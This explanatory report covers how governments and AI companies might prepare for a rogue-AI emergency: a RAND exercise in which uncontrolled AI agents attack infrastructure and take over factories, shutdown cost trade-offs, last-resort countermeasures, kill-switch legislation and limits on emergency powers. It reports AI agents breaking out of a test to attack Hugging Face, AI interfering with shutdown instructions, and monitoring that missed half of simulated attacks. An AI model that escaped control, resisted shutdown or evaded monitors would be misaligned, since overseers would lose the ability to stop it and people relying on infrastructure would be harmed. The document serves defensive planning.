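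In the first half, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, spread through computer systems worldwide, and were taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and their motives were unknown.

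The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. The first response was incompatible with the other two, because a government can hardly mobilise against a country while asking for its close cooperation.

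They also disagreed about the public's role. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Others thought this would wreck equipment the country needed and make the crisis worse.

Players did find steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, which they called "no-regret" options. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. An official who doesn't know who is attacking could start with these steps.

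The players thought the government lacked much of what it would need:

- It had no good way to shut down selected machines, and no clear list of the infrastructure most at risk. Private companies own most of these systems, and some of the makers are abroad.
- It couldn't quickly analyse an AI model or trace who had made it, because most of the experts work for AI companies.
- It needed communications that a rogue AI could not have compromised, and backups for finance, food and health care.
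- It had no prepared way to counterattack, and no private channel to China for this kind of crisis.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second half of the exercise. RAND chose the culprit and the scale of the attack, so the exercise doesn't show how likely such a crisis is. It also didn't test whether the missing capabilities would have helped, though RAND says players in future runs may have some of them. It is better evidence of how such a meeting might go and how much time officials could lose arguing about the culprit.

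### A false alarm or a late response

A plan also has to settle how sure people must be before they act. Suppose an AI company receives an alarm about a model that thousands of businesses use, and it has three choices:

- It can take an hour to check. If the alarm is real, the agents do another $950 million of damage in that hour.
- It can disconnect the suspect agents at once and then check. This costs $5 million if the alarm is false, and prevents four fifths of the extra damage if it is real.
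- It can shut the whole model down at once. This costs customers $50 million if the alarm is false, and prevents all the extra damage if it is real.

If the alarm is real, the model has to go down in the end whatever the company chose, so that outage doesn't affect the comparison. The table gives the total cost for every real alarm, including the false ones that come with it:

| Response | 1 alarm in 100 is real | 1 in 10 is real | 1 in 4 is real |
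|---|---|---|---|
| Check first | $950 million | $950 million | $950 million |
| Disconnect the suspects, then check | $685 million | $235 million | $205 million |
| Shut everything down | $4,950 million | $450 million | $150 million |

Shutting everything down is the best choice only if more than about 19 percent of alarms are real, and checking first is best only if fewer than about 0.7 percent are. Between those figures, the company should take the limited step, which is a good reason to have one ready.

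Backups can make shutting everything down the least expensive option. If customers could switch to another system, a false shutdown might cost them $5 million instead of $50 million. Shutting everything down would then cost $495 million even when only one alarm in 100 is real, which is less than either alternative in the table. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that a country's leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know that people will still have food and medicine.

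The example leaves out real attacks that set off no alarm, and current monitoring misses many attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports a test of the monitoring that Anthropic described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. In ten trials, the monitoring never caught 20 of the 40 attacks simulated for the test and caught only eight every time.

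### Last resorts

If a plan fails and a hostile AI spreads around the world, governments would have few options left. Another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines three that the United States might in theory use quickly and without waiting for other countries. It finds serious problems with all three. It does not cover local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

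The most destructive option is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. A global effect would probably take hundreds of explosions. Nobody can know how much damage they would do without trying it, and ordinary walls weaken the pulse, perhaps especially those of large data centres. Power grids are more exposed, and people need them at least as much as an AI does. If the AI survived on protected machines, people would have badly damaged their own infrastructure without stopping it. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

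Shutting down the internet would make it harder for an AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies. But the internet has no central switch, and its designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. Companies and other organisations in several countries would probably have to act together, and a capable AI might still find other ways to spread and communicate. The shutdown would also disrupt banks, hospitals and emergency services. Even if it worked, it would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

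The third option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. One kind of program would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, but it might lose that competition. Another would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. To beat an opponent that has no restrictions, this program would need so much freedom that it could become a second rogue AI. Its one clear advantage is that its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

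Vermeer thinks this last option is the most likely of the three to work, but calls it highly speculative. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper, thinks such programs could help contain an AI but would be more useful for removing it afterwards, because they don't immediately cut it off from the power and networks it depends on.

Vermeer concludes that preventing such a crisis matters most, and that planning with other countries beforehand would allow less harmful responses. Governments that had already agreed on a procedure could cut off particular regions or data centres together, while a government acting alone at the last minute would have only much less targeted options.

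### Who can order a shutdown at the end of 2026

The US government has no clear legal power to order a company to shut down a dangerous model. When officials worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu's office. In July, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create that power.

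The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make large AI companies keep the ability to stop their models, cut off users, and suspend particular accounts. It would cover models that cost more than $100 million to train, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to slow down or shut down a model. A company that defied the order could pay up to $20 million a day.

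The bill would give the country a named decision-maker and require companies to preserve a model's weights and activity records, which investigators would need. It has two gaps. The first is that the secretary can give an order only after deciding that an incident "has occurred". That could still be before anyone is hurt, because an AI's interference with a shutdown instruction can count as an incident.

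The other, more serious gap is that the bill leaves out incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began in a test with an unreleased model. Lieu's office says the bill addresses that attack, but the published draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, so its drafters may not have had such a case in mind. A lawyer could argue that a test stops being structured once agents break out of it, but it would be better to settle that question before an emergency.

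On 26 November the bill was still in committee. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January. Other bills have moved just as slowly. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September, and the Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House eight days later. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for controlling agents.

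Prospects are somewhat better in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), AP expects progress to be difficult, partly because President Trump resists measures that could slow the industry. The accord he signed in September with the heads of the largest AI companies is voluntary.

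The secretary would also need staff to use this power, and would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, has urged lawmakers to make sure the agency has the people and money to help defend hospitals, water systems and power grids.

The states are ahead on reporting. California already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours from 1 January 2027. These reports help others learn from an incident, but they arrive too late to help stop it. Broadband Breakfast reports that a rival bill in the House would have barred states from adding their own incident-reporting requirements. One of its sponsors proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand.

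For now, the AI companies would have to act first. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company is working towards fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases, and has reported that it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. People will therefore probably take much longer to decide on a shutdown than to carry it out.

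Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have been privately rehearsing for disasters in which an AI disrupts banks, telecommunications or power. OpenAI confirmed that it runs such exercises and said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Some of the planning concerns how to inform Congress after a disaster. Rehearsing alone may improve a company's own response, but the players in RAND's exercise needed companies and government to act together within hours.

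### Models that are hard to switch off

A shutdown order works best when one company runs the model on its own computers. Even then, according to Axios, no single switch turns off a powerful system, because it runs on many machines. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is now on phones and laptops as well as in data centres. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," Wilson said.

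A popular model is also hard to switch off because thousands of businesses could suddenly lose their ordering or customer service. Smaller companies are especially vulnerable because they tend to depend on the same few models. The bill would have regulators consider moving customers to a backup or an earlier version, which would help if only the new version is faulty.

Organisations can prepare by listing the AI models they use, what each one is connected to, and how they would manage without it. Most are not prepared to stop even their own agents. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals cited by ITPro, 79 percent had no tested way to shut down an active agent.

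Downloadable models are the hardest case because a developer can withdraw the original but can't reach copies of the weights on other people's computers. Somani and colleagues add that people can modify such models with little oversight, which makes problems harder to detect. The Kill Switch Act would do little here, because it covers companies that offer their models as a service and exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use.

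In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed advanced chips that would work only with a valid licence. Authorities could then cut off a model's computing power without finding every copy of it. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to harden them against tampering, and all the countries with access to such chips would need to cooperate. Chips already in use would presumably keep working without a licence, so the precaution would take effect only in later years.

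### Limits on emergency powers

The power to shut down AI could do harm if misused. The Cato Institute points out that many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, and that these laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who declares an emergency may be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and seize private property. These powers would be available in an AI emergency even if they had nothing to do with AI.

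Cato's main example is Covid-19. During the pandemic, Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers, when the argument had become partisan. Cato wants legislators to set limits on AI emergencies beforehand:

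- A declaration should rest on facts that others can verify, such as a finding by technical experts independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a company's internal warning shouldn't be enough.
- It should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short time, such as 14 days.
- It should expire after a fixed period, and each renewal should need a new vote and new evidence. The law should list which powers apply to AI.

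The demand for verified facts is the hardest to reconcile with a fast response. RAND's players had to give their first advice before anyone knew who was attacking, and an independent panel might take weeks to reach a finding. Cato replies that its limits wouldn't stop a governor from acting in the first hours. That is true of the time limits, but a strict evidence rule could delay action unless it applied only to extending an emergency.

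The Kill Switch Act meets some of these demands. It lists the actions the secretary may order, requires them to be proportionate, and makes the secretary report each order to Congress. A company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days. But the order stays in force in the meantime, and if the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The bill doesn't require an independent finding or a vote in Congress, and it doesn't set an expiration date for orders. Congress could fix this by letting a first order run for a few days on the secretary's judgment alone and requiring outside experts to confirm the danger before any extension.
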